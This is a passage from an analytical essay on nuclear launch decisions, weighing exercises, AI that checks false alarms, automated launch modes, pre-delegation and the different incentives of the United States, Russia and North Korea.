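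Practice can help leaders use the decision time better, though it doesn't extend it. Chambers and colleagues suggest yearly exercises for the president's senior advisers and a handbook that sets out what each nuclear-armed adversary might do and who should advise the president. They rank better preparation and procedures among the measures that would bring the most benefit for the least cost. The obstacles are busy schedules and the fear that news of a poor performance might leak. An adviser who has done only one exercise may also rely on it too heavily in a real crisis.

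AI could help by checking warnings. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alert is false and present the case for restraint. Engineers would train it on past false alarms, but serious ones are few and had very different causes, so the program might fail to recognize one with an unfamiliar cause.

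Even if the program disputed nine in ten serious false alarms and only one in ten real attacks, an alarm it left undisputed would be only about 8 percent likely to be real, as in the earlier example of a president with the same error rates. The president should therefore not treat an undisputed alarm as confirmed. Falcone and colleagues also warn that because a warning system correctly reports "no attack" almost all the time, its operators may come to think it more accurate than it is.

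Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI would greatly benefit early warning, but that "pressing the button must stay with the president".

The table compares the options for the United States. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Option | Time gained | Risk of a mistaken launch | Graded choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
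| AI in automatic mode | Up to 13 minutes, but none for a president to think | Higher | Only the prepared responses | Unknown |
| Decide under attack | A few hours | Lower if cancellation works | Yes, and he can revise it | Low, but most silo missiles may be lost |
| More submarines at sea, mobile missiles | Hours or longer | Lower | Yes | Moderate for submarines, high for mobile missiles |
| Hardened communications | Hours or longer | Lower | Yes | High |
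| Pre-delegation to people | Hours, for a commander | Lower after false alarms, higher from unauthorised use | Depends on the commander | Low |
| Lower alert rates | Hours or days | Lower in peacetime, disputed in a crisis | Yes, with other forces | Low |
| Exercises | None | Lower | Yes | Advisers' time |
| AI that checks warnings | Seconds or minutes | Lower if people do not over-trust it | Yes | Moderate |
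| Pre-emption | None | Much higher | No attack to answer | High |
| Equal danger for the enemy | None | Higher, on the enemy's side | Unchanged | High |

No single alternative covers every attack, but a delayed order, resilient communications and limited pre-delegation would together cover most of them. Automatic mode would still have an advantage if an attack killed everyone with authority and cut off the commanders, provided the machine's own sensors and links survived or it sent the order before the first explosion.

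### States with more vulnerable forces

According to the introduction to ChinaTalk's conversation between McGuire and Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. Russia does have more reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate. Rethink Priorities estimates that between 450 and 1,240 Russian warheads would survive a first strike, and the low end of that range is less than half the low end for the United States. Russia also relies more on land-based missiles.

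The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* (2017) describes a lasting fear among Russian leaders that the United States could disarm them with precise non-nuclear weapons. Russia keeps missile submarines and nuclear bombers at the same bases as ordinary ships and aircraft. An American attack on those bases in a conventional war could therefore look like the start of a disarming strike. A leader who expects such a strike to destroy most of his forces has more to lose by waiting, so he might launch on weaker evidence.

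But even 450 warheads could devastate the United States, and Russia's behaviour suggests it has only limited fear of a surprise attack. Chambers and colleagues note that Russia and China keep most of their mobile nuclear forces in garrisons and ports during peacetime. Either country could protect more of these forces by dispersing them. And if Russia does need an automated system, it needs something like Perimeter, not an AI that chooses among graded responses on the basis of a warning.

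North Korea has a stronger reason to worry. Chambers and colleagues consider a country with a moderately sized, less sophisticated arsenal the most likely target of an American attempt to destroy nuclear forces before they are used, and give North Korea as their example. A delayed order to retaliate would be of little use to its leader if the attack left no missiles. He could hide mobile launchers or give their crews authority to launch in advance, but he might also find automation attractive, especially if the United States had a policy of pre-emption.
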